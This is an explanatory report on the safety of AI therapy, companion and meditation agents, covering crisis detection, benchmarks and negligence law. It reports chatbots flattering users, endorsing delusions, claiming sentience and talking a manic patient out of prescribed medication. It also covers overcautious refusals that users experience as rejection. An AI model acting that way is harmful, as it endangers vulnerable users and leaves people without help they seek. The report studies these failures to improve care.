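Some harms, such as suicide attempts among people with depression, occur whatever treatment people receive, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether an agent has made them more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in suicide attempts from one in 1,000 people to two in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 people in each group.

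The people in these trials were also at lower risk than many people who use chatbots. Huang's team excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness, and Kuta's excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Staff or clinicians monitored the users of Therabot, Kai and Huang's chatbot and could intervene. This supervision may partly explain a low rate of harm, so a company that removes it can't assume the rate will stay low.

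Monitoring after release, as in the TEMPO pilot, can cover more people but does not by itself provide a control group. A randomised trial with 47,000 participants would be very large for a university, but it would involve fewer than one in 20,000 of ChatGPT's users. A company with that many users could randomly assign those who consent to one of two versions of its safeguards and count the serious events in each group, including events among people who had stopped using the product.

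## Can an agent recognise a crisis and respond to it safely?

Trials of therapy agents provide little evidence about emergencies, because several excluded people at high risk and had staff ready to step in. Most evidence on how software handles a suicidal user comes from simulated conversations, which can test what an agent writes but not whether a person in crisis then gets help.

### From a message to human help

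Suppose a man using a therapy agent writes that his family would manage better without him. The agent has to notice the risk, judge how urgent it is, reply in a way that keeps him talking, and pass him to a human. Someone then has to confirm that the human responded. If each of these five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 59% of the time.

An agent can miss a crisis because people often hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that clinicians also listen for indirect signs, such as feeling like a burden or feeling cut off from other people. The strongest predictors are past self-harm and suicide attempts, but most AI systems have no access to a user's history.

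Judging urgency is hard even for professionals. Six clinicians rated transcripts for *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave the same severity rating for suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, such as high and imminent. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, said that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years (quoted in Saltz and Leibowicz). An agent can't be expected to predict which ones, but it can ask whether the person is thinking of suicide and has a plan, as trained volunteers do.

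An agent's reply can fail by ignoring the danger, agreeing that things are hopeless or ending the conversation. Handing a user in crisis over to a human is harder for a general-purpose assistant than for a therapy agent with its own clinicians. Vowels and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots usually can't verify who or where a user is, contact local services or confirm that the person received support. These chatbots can give a phone number, but the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources and many got the details wrong.

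Some people also avoid hotlines because they fear being held in hospital against their will. People consulted by Saltz and Leibowicz stressed that an emergency police visit can itself be dangerous, particularly for minorities who face more police violence. Software that called the police whenever it detected risk would therefore harm some of the people it was meant to protect.

Researchers have paid the least attention to what happens after a referral. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance Related to Conversational* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 reports on conversational agents for people with cancer, who often have depression or anxiety. Only eight reports described crisis escalation or referral, and only four assessed safety or planned to.

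### What a detector's score means

Some developers rely on the model that holds the conversation to detect a crisis, while others add separate software. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a design in which one chatbot talks to the user and another monitors for risk. Limbic's phone therapist, Unpacked, screens each message and sends a patient at risk to a human instead of the language model. Unpacked excludes patients with suicidal ideation at the start, so the detector is mainly for people whose risk emerges or is discovered later.

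Innolitics reports that Limbic's detector, which looks for suicidal ideation or a risk of abuse to others, had an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. F1 combines two measures. Sensitivity is the share of risky messages that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly risky:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

A perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.69 could mean that the detector finds 90% of risky messages and that 56% of its alarms are real, or the two percentages could be swapped. It would miss 10% of risky messages in the first case and 44% in the second, so a buyer needs both figures. Innolitics notes that Limbic published few details of these tests.

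F1 also depends on how common risk is in the test data. For example, a service might have 10,000 conversations, 50 of which involve real risk. Its detector might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it leaves 95% of safe conversations unflagged.

| | Real risk | No real risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Detector stays silent | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
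| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only one alarm in 12 is real, and the F1 score is 0.15. If half the conversations had involved risk, the same detector would have scored 0.92. A company could therefore publish a high score from a test set with many crises and still overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the 543 alarms take about 90 hours to check, of which 7.5 are spent on people at real risk. A service with 10,000 conversations a day would need about 15 clinicians, each checking alarms for six hours. At a million conversations a day, it would need about 1,500. The staff would also see 11 false alarms for every real one, which could make them slower to believe the next one.

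The company could make the detector less sensitive. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity fell to 80%, the detector would raise about 140 alarms, which would take 23 hours to check. But it would miss ten people in danger instead of five. The number of staff the company assigns to check alarms therefore affects how many people in danger the service will miss.

These figures assume one judgment per conversation. A detector that checks every message has more chances to be wrong. If its specificity were 95% per message and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 64% of safe 20-message conversations.

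### Scores on simulated crises

A 2025 Stanford study of therapy chatbots drew wide attention to dangerous replies. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) cites what appears to be this study as evidence of stigma and inappropriate affirmation. In another study, described in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of research from 2021 to 2025, 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services. The best models of 2026 rarely fail so obviously in a short test.

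K-Bench tests 33 models in 125 configurations, which vary the instructions and the amount of reasoning. Each configuration talked with the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. The conversations involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or none of these. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on handling risk, with 96.1 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored highest overall. The weakest configuration scored 52.4 on risk.

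The models differed most in how well they asked about danger. They averaged 99.8 on clinical judgment but 79.9 on exploring risk, where one configuration scored 22.1. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) also separates noticing a risk from confirming it, which requires at least one clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts. If an agent replies with sympathy but never asks this, it has to guess what to do next.

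*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and set weighted criteria for a good reply to each. A panel of three AI judges, checked against clinicians, then scored 25 models. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Muse Spark wrote the longest replies, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh.

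The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. When models fully recognised a crisis, they left out at least one recommended resource or safety step 35.3% of the time. Most of these incomplete replies offered some other route to help, but in a sample of them, 8% offered nothing adequate to the danger. If that sample is typical, models failed to offer adequate help in about 3% of the crises they had fully recognised.

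The two benchmarks measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap between their scores. Rein and colleagues score only the final reply, based on whether it takes specific actions. Vowels and colleagues don't penalise a model for steps the conversation never reached, and many conversations ended before safety planning or referral. A K-Bench score of 96 is therefore good evidence that a model can talk about risk, but weaker evidence that it can complete a hand-over. GPT-4o also played the patients and judged the replies, although its ratings matched those the clinicians agreed on 94.2% of the time.

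### Products and the models inside them

People use finished products, which can behave quite differently from the models inside them. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested public versions of six products between May and July 2026. The team, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Some had suicidal thoughts and others had a plan. The team ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

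Another model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour such as validating harmful beliefs, discouraging human contact or helping with a plan. One reply could receive several flags. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five flags.

| Product | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
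| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character called "Therapist" did worse than the one called "Bully Cheerleader", so the names were a poor guide for users choosing between them. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still produced repeated harmful behaviour in most of them. Its rate of repeated harmful behaviour rose from 65% when users had suicidal thoughts to 100% when they had a plan, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. Even Claude Sonnet 5 was flagged at least once in 46.7% of conversations.

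The large gaps between products are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but GPT-5.4 may not have applied them correctly. It may also have judged GPT-5.5 too leniently, since both are OpenAI models. The simulated users were Singaporean and sometimes wrote in Singlish, which some products may have handled less well than others.

A company that builds a therapy agent usually connects its software to a language model through an application programming interface (API), so the agent may lack the protections of the consumer app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in March 2026. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions, each 100 times through the app and 100 times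 through the API.

When asked the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the apps. For the next most dangerous group of questions, the rates were 80.1% and 48.4%. The researchers gave the API versions no instructions, so a developer who adds good ones should get safer replies. But a developer can't assume that an agent built on the model behind ChatGPT will be as cautious as ChatGPT.

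Purpose-built software can be more cautious than general-purpose models. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares Ash, Slingshot AI's support chatbot, with three GPT-5 models on prompts about suicide and self-harm. Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% to 44% for the GPT models. When testers added that the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10%. A safe response takes more than refusing dangerous requests, and these prompts did not test whether Ash could help a suicidal person over a long conversation.

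### Long conversations

A chatbot whose first few replies are safe may still give unsafe ones an hour later. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, including depression and mania, and the model playing the users tried to draw out unsafe replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

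The scores rose as the conversations went on, which may partly reflect a simulated user that kept pushing when many real users would not. But someone in despair may well keep returning to the same hopeless thought, and an agent that tries to be agreeable may gradually give in. Newer versions of the same chatbot were generally safer, except for Grok, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest of the nine.

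In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, by about 0.4 points, and the effect lasted for the five turns they measured. This supports checking replies before users see them, as Unpacked does. A bad reply can harm the user who reads it, and it can also make later replies less safe because it becomes part of the text that the model continues.

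Rein and colleagues had people test Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 20 much longer conversations, each of about 40 exchanges. Eighteen (90%) contained at least one violation. The most common violations were flattery or agreement that kept the user engaged, emotional dependence, and reinforcement of psychosis. The testers were trying to make a single small model fail, so the 90% doesn't indicate how often violations occur in ordinary use. But the results show that a model can pass short tests and still fail under sustained pressure.

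Nobody can yet say reliably when such conversations go wrong. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to judge safety turn by turn in some of the shorter conversations, but the clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance, and the researchers dropped the analysis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift into crisis over days or weeks. No benchmark described here follows a user for that long. A company could notice the change if it kept enough of a user's history, but it would then hold a detailed record of the weeks when that person was most distressed.

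### What AI companies report

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its users' crises, but its estimates and test scores describe only conversations and replies. They don't show how many of the roughly 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent called a hotline, or whether anyone answered.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit replies that encourage self-harm, and that all three direct users in danger to crisis services. Saltz and Leibowicz note that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged their safeguards can weaken in long conversations. They also found that AI companies develop safeguards largely in isolation, because legal concerns and competition discourage them from sharing information. The companies have no common rule for when to escalate or how to measure success, so their test scores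 can't be compared.

New York and California already require companion chatbots to refer users at risk to crisis services. A company can meet such a requirement by displaying a phone number. To learn whether referrals work, it would have to ask users later whether they reached anyone, or arrange with a hotline to count contacts from its product without identifying the callers.

### When caution feels like rejection

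A company that fears missing a crisis can have its software refuse to discuss suicide, or answer every mention of it with a hotline number. Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues note in *Governance-ready AI in mental health* (2026) that users may experience generic warnings or sudden redirection as rejection. Ni and Yang describe someone who felt deeply understood by a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation and left them distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Their evidence is a few users' accounts, and nobody knows how often this harm occurs or whether it makes people less likely to seek help.

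Overly cautious replies can also leave out useful advice. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study in which only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content. A filter that blocks the wrong conversations can be worse. One model that Rein and colleagues tested returned no text in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

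Ni and Yang propose a gradual hand-over called the Compassionate Completion Standard. The agent explains at the start that it is software with safety rules. If danger emerges, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the distress and explains in plain words what it can't discuss. It then offers options, such as a calming exercise, help writing a message to a friend or a plan for calling a helpline, and checks that the user agrees with the next step.

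Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. It would appeal to someone who needs time before talking to a person, but in an emergency, several exchanges about the agent's rules could delay help. The final stage also invites the user to come back and continue, which could encourage dependence on the agent.

Goel and colleagues tested a related idea on social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, rather than on patients. They gave eight models each post alone, with a label describing its suicidal content, with a protocol written with clinicians, and with both the label and the protocol. The protocol included instructions for acknowledging the distress, asking about immediate safety and pointing to support, which varied across three levels of concern.

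Most of the models rarely refused to engage with a post, but Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused 21% to 28% of the time. Adding the label reduced refusals without making the replies safer, and reducing refusals can make a model more dangerous. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the label cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with at least one problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

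On the same posts, that share fell to between 1.9% and 3.3% across the eight models with both the label and the protocol. The protocol alone did nearly as well, but Vowels and colleagues found that general instructions to act therapeutically made almost no difference on average and helped mainly weaker models. Crisis-specific instructions may work better than a general therapeutic role, or the results may differ because Goel's team tested mostly smaller models, which had more room to improve.

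An AI judge scored the replies in Goel's experiment, and no suicidal person read them. The protocol probably also includes some of the judge's scoring criteria. A company could test the protocol properly by randomly assigning consenting users to it or to the company's usual crisis message, with clinicians on call for both groups, and comparing how many users in each group reached a human and how quickly.

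## Altered states and agents that agree with false beliefs

Crisis protocols for suicidal users rely on the user being able to answer a question, judge a suggestion and call a phone number. People in an altered state can lose all of these abilities. Someone who has taken a large dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, may treat a passing remark as a revelation, forget having taken a drug or be unable to read their phone.

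An agent also learns little about a user's physical health from text. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors, and a chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a racing heart and a mild fever, which can be signs of a physical illness that needs urgent treatment. Hospital staff could measure both, which an agent with only her messages could not have done.

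### Chatbots as trip sitters

Some people taking psychedelics now use a chatbot in place of a trip sitter, a sober person who watches over them. Al-Sibai's *People Are Taking Massive Doses of Psychedelic Drugs and Using AI* names ChatGPT and two specialised bots, TripSitAI and The Shaman. NDTV's *People Using AI Chatbots As Tripsitter When Using Psychedelics, Sparking Concerns* describes a man named Peter who used ChatGPT for support after eating eight grams of mushrooms. Both articles draw on a 2025 report in MIT Technology Review, and neither shows how many people do this or how often it goes badly.

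Part of the appeal of an AI trip sitter is cost. According to GreenState's *AI is guiding psychedelic trips*, legitimate psychedelic therapy can cost thousands of dollars a session, and professional sitters are very hard to find outside states with regulated psilocybin, such as Oregon and Colorado.

A human sitter can take away the car keys, notice that someone is overheating and call an ambulance for a person who can't. A clinic can also screen people beforehand and control the dose. These safeguards matter most during the worst trips. In *Survey study of challenging experiences after ingesting psilocybin mushrooms*, Barrett, Bradstreet and Carbonaro asked 1,993 people about their most difficult psilocybin experience, and 11% reported having put themselves or others at risk of physical harm. The rate for an ordinary trip is presumably much lower.

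A psychotherapist quoted by GreenState said that in good psychedelic therapy, the therapist tries to say as little as possible. A chatbot can't sit quietly with someone because it responds only when the user types, which keeps drawing the user back to a screen.

The risk can continue after the drug wears off. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", or making sense of a trip afterwards.

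He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him "You're not broken. You're expanding". It gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that hospital doctors had prescribed, and he refused it. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he recovered over the following weeks. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT".

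### Unusual states without drugs

*Altered States of Consciousness are Prevalent and Insufficiently Supported Clinically* (Wright, Galante and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,135 people, 45% of whom reported at least one sudden unusual mental event while not on mind-altering substances. The most common were a sense that everything was unreal (17%), a feeling of oneness with the world or God (15%) and ecstatic thrills (15%).

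The 45% figure is probably too high for the general public. More than half of the sample were readers of a rationalist blog, 52% of whom reported such events, compared with 38% of a British panel and 33% of an American one. The figure also covers events from any cause, and many respondents may never have meditated, although Harvard Gazette's *Meditation provides calming solace — except when it doesn’t* (2025) calls the states "meditation-related".

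People more often reported lasting benefits than lasting harm. Still, 13% of the whole sample had suffered at least moderately after such an event, and 1.1% described the suffering as life-threatening. Of those who suffered, 63% had not sought help, so an agent may be the first one they tell.

The same research group then looked for risk factors. According to *Risk Factors for Emergence of Sudden Unusual Mental or Somatic Experiences*, the four strongest were:

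- having attempted divine, magical or occult practices
- past use of psychedelics
- contemplation of mysteries
- total lifetime meditation outside retreats.

People who prayed were less likely to have these experiences. Mindfulness of the body and loving-kindness meditation made unusual states more common but, as Harvard Gazette reports, did not disproportionately increase suffering. *Differential relationship between meditation methods and psychotic-like and mystical experiences*, a separate survey of 613 people, found that psychotic-like experiences were more common among those who had done more meditation aimed at an "empty state" without content.

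These surveys can't establish cause, because people prone to strange experiences may be drawn to occult practices or emptiness meditation in the first place. But a meditation agent can take precautions without proof of cause, such as asking new users about psychedelics and not suggesting emptiness practices to someone who has just described hearing voices.

### How agreement can strengthen a delusion

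Suppose a woman comes home from a retreat and keeps waking at 3:33 in the morning. She asks a meditation agent whether this means something. The agent replies that many traditions see such patterns as a call, and that she seems unusually open to it.

She then asks what she is being called to do, taking the call for granted as the agent did in its first reply. The agent builds on this shared assumption and suggests that she may be meant to teach. By the end of the week her mission has a name. When she mentions that her sister is worried, the agent replies that people with a calling are often misunderstood. Any one of these replies, read alone, might not seem alarming.

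Her confidence can grow even if she reasons well. Say she starts out thinking that there is a 1% chance the mission is real, which is odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that the agent is twice as likely to agree with her if the mission is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each agreement then doubles the odds, so after *n* agreements they are

(1/99) × 2ⁿ.

After seven agreements she should think the mission is 56% likely, and after ten, 91%. But if the agent would have agreed with her either way, its agreement is not evidence, and her odds should have stayed at 1 to 99. Her mistake is about the agent, and she can't easily discover it from inside the conversation.

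*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal model of this problem, in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion. Restricting the chatbot to factual statements reduces the spiralling but does not end it. One likely reason is that the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. The agent could truthfully tell the woman that religious figures have reported being woken in the night, and leave out that most people wake at night and remember only the striking times. A rule against false statements is therefore not enough, and the agent also has to offer the ordinary explanation.

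A developer can make the problem worse by instructing the model to be too warm. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) reports that mildly supportive instructions improved replies with little loss of safety. With strongly validating instructions, replies sounded warmer but did less to steer users away from harmful goals. Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen became less safe, while Claude and MiniMax stayed safe. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a possible countermeasure, in which software scores the user's messages for signs of delusion and adjusts the replies to the current score. This substantially reduced the growth of delusion-related language.

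### Chat logs and model tests

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) finds three main themes in reported cases. Some people believe they are having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths about reality, some believe the AI is conscious or even godlike, and some believe it loves them back.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how such conversations develop. It draws on 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. One of them had talked with the chatbot about the psychedelic DMT and new discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Across the logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations continued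 for longer after such messages.

Many of these participants came from a support group, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The study included no logs from unharmed users, so nobody can tell from it whether 37.5% is unusual. Chatbots may flatter nearly everyone, and most users may take little notice.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested other models by replaying 589 excerpts from 18 users' real conversations with chatbots. Each model replied to each user message, and an AI judge checked the replies for delusion-related behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The original chatbots had shown these behaviours 86.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for Grok 4.20 without reasoning, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

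GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. They had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with this second score than with the original replies, and the improvement is still large. However, the judge was another OpenAI model and may have been lenient.

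An extra 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, even after adjusting for the chatbot's behaviour earlier in the conversation. These histories contain another model's flattery, so the test shows whether a model can pull a user out of a spiral it did not start. A company faces the same problem when it updates its model partway through a user's conversation.

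In late 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a stressed and sleepless man who gradually became psychotic over a simulated month, with one message for each day (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). His delusions came to include the AI. The table shows when some of the models first treated his state as a possible clinical problem, and on how many days they advised him to use the chatbot less or stop.

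| Model | First clinical framing | Days with advice to step away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Reacting earlier is not always better. On day 3 the man had described only mild oddities, and the researchers regard Claude Haiku's reaction as premature. A real user might have left for a more agreeable chatbot. GPT-5.1 recognised that he was ill but made a different mistake by continuing to present itself as his helper. Each model had only one conversation, the man's messages never changed in response to the replies, and newer models have since replaced these. The table is therefore better evidence of how a model can fail than of which company's products are safe now.

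Spiritual projects may be especially hard for models to recognise as dangerous. In the simulations for *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), one model firmly refused to act as a user's soulmate and gave emergency numbers when the user hinted at suicide. But every model did badly when a user described a planned cult as a commune or retreat.

### Whether the chatbot caused the episode

A chatbot can be involved in a psychotic episode without having caused it. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and had become the object of the delusion in six. It seemed to have set off symptoms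 in a previously healthy person in only three.

For 17 of the 28, this was a first psychotic episode. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be particularly harmful at that stage. But people who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly and withdraw from others, which could lead them to spend their nights talking to a chatbot. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, but chatbot use was growing at the same time.

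The 28 patients are 0.013% of those whose records the team searched. This is probably an underestimate, because the search could find only cases where a clinician had recorded the chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues say the figure converges with OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07%, but OpenAI counted users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, and most of them may have been ill before they started using ChatGPT.

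The case of the man who took mushrooms shows why it helps to ask separately whether an agent contributed to an episode and whether it influenced the patient's behaviour. Shah and Morrin think that the drugs were the more likely cause of his mania, and lack of sleep could also have contributed. His recovery doesn't show what caused it, because he stopped using ChatGPT, stopped taking drugs and began treatment at about the same time. The evidence that ChatGPT influenced his refusal of olanzapine is much stronger, since he gave its advice as a reason. An agent that talks a manic patient out of prescribed medicine is unsafe even if it didn't contribute to the mania.

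Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, but they could randomly assign healthy volunteers to agents that differ in sycophancy and measure how firmly the volunteers came to hold a mildly odd belief. Shah and Morrin cite research in which sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. That makes the mechanism plausible, but a stronger opinion is very different from psychosis. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that sycophancy and false output contribute to delusions by interacting with a person's existing vulnerabilities. This explanation fits the Vanderbilt cases better than the idea that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic.

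### A meditator whose self has vanished

A man who has meditated daily for four months might tell a meditation agent that there is nobody here any more and that his hands are typing by themselves. Many Buddhist traditions teach that the self is an illusion, so he may have had the experience that the practice is meant to produce. He may also be dissociating or becoming psychotic.

His description alone won't settle the question. *A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (Pons, Galante and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people who had felt detached from themselves or the world because of meditation with 61 who had felt this way for other reasons, such as stress or trauma. The groups' scores on a standard scale of such experiences did not differ significantly, and 62% of the meditators scored above the clinical cutoff. But the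 meditators found the experience more pleasant on average and more often gave it a spiritual meaning. Over a third of the meditators had their first episode within 100 hours of practice, so four months is not too soon for one.

The better clues are how he feels about the experience, what he believes about it and how he is coping. The table gives rough pointers and is not a diagnostic test.

| | Expected effect of practice | Dissociation | Onset of psychosis or mania |
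|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Calm or meaningful, if strange | Numb, unreal, often frightening | Urgent, suspicious or elated |
| Belief | He can question what it means | It feels *as if* he were unreal, and he knows it is a feeling | He is certain he has died, been chosen or come under outside control |
| Daily life | He works, eats and sleeps as usual | He struggles with work or feels cut off from people | He hardly sleeps, or others can't follow what he says |
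| Course | It passes, or stays without causing trouble | It persists against his wishes | It escalates over days or weeks |

These columns overlap. More than half of the meditators who answered a question about timing reported at least one permanent change, so a lasting experience isn't necessarily an illness. Dissociation can be pleasant, and someone who is calm at first may stop sleeping a week later. Pons and colleagues excluded people whose experiences had occurred only during psychosis, so their results can't show how to tell such experiences apart from psychosis.

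The agent should first stop giving meditation instructions. It could then ask, one or two questions at a time:

- when this began, and whether it comes and goes
- how much he has slept in the past three nights, and whether he is eating
- whether he has taken any drugs or done any fast breathing exercises
- whether he has a fever, a head injury or confusion
- whether he hears voices, or feels that he has a mission or that someone is controlling him
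- whether he has thought of harming himself or anyone else
- whether someone is with him, and what that person has noticed.

Fast breathing belongs on the list because hyperventilation may cause or worsen feelings of detachment, as *An exploratory study of breathwork-induced altered states of consciousness in experienced practitioners* notes. The last question may be the most useful, because people who are becoming manic often feel better than ever. In Shah and Morrin's case, the man's partner and a friend were worried, while he was mainly concerned about his insomnia.

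A safe first reply might be: "I can't tell from here what this is. Some meditators experience this and are fine, but sometimes it means a person needs help soon. Let's leave meditation alone for today. How much have you slept?" The agent should not call the experience an awakening, which could strengthen a delusion, or psychosis, which could terrify a man who is well. It can suggest that he open his eyes, eat something and spend the evening with someone he trusts.

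If he is distressed or struggling but sleeping and thinking clearly, he needs a clinician within days, and perhaps a teacher who knows these states. If he has barely slept for several nights, hears voices or is certain of a mission, he needs a person to assess him the same day. If he is confused or has a fever, or there is any immediate danger, he needs emergency services.

The agent shouldn't treat a history of psychedelic use as a sign that a user isn't psychotic. Matthew Sacchet, who was senior author on the study of risk factors, suggests in Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight* that such factors may help clinicians distinguish spiritual difficulties from psychosis. But drugs can also set off psychosis, so an agent that concluded from the mushrooms that the problem was spiritual would repeat ChatGPT's mistake.

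He may answer that he has never felt better and wants a deeper practice. The agent can't make him see a doctor, but it can decline to guide him further until someone has seen him in person.

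## Who owes the user a duty of care?

Suppose a meditation agent keeps guiding a man who has hardly slept for a week, and he walks into traffic because he believes nothing can hurt him. A therapist this careless could be liable for his injuries, because therapists owe their patients a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure them. It is less clear whether the agent's maker owes him the same duty.

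### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is the usual legal claim against someone who injures another person through carelessness. The injured person normally has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a Florida case over the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI. The defendants argued that they owed him no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the negligence claim to proceed without such a relationship. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot and were in a position to control that risk. A company that sells a therapy agent to people with depression would find it even harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

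**Breach.** A defendant breaches the duty by failing to take reasonable care. American lawyers sometimes express the test as a formula, in which leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a company could pay $300,000 a year for a clinician to check alarms overnight, which would prevent one death every ten years. If a court valued a death at $10 million, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, so the company should have hired the clinician.

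Nobody knows *P*, the probability of harm, because trials of therapy agents are too small to measure rare harms. Courts also look at what others in the same field do, but Brenner and colleagues describe the standard of care for clinicians who use AI as largely undefined. Benchmarks may help define a standard for makers. If most competing agents ask a despairing user about suicide and one doesn't, its maker will struggle to argue that the omission was reasonable.

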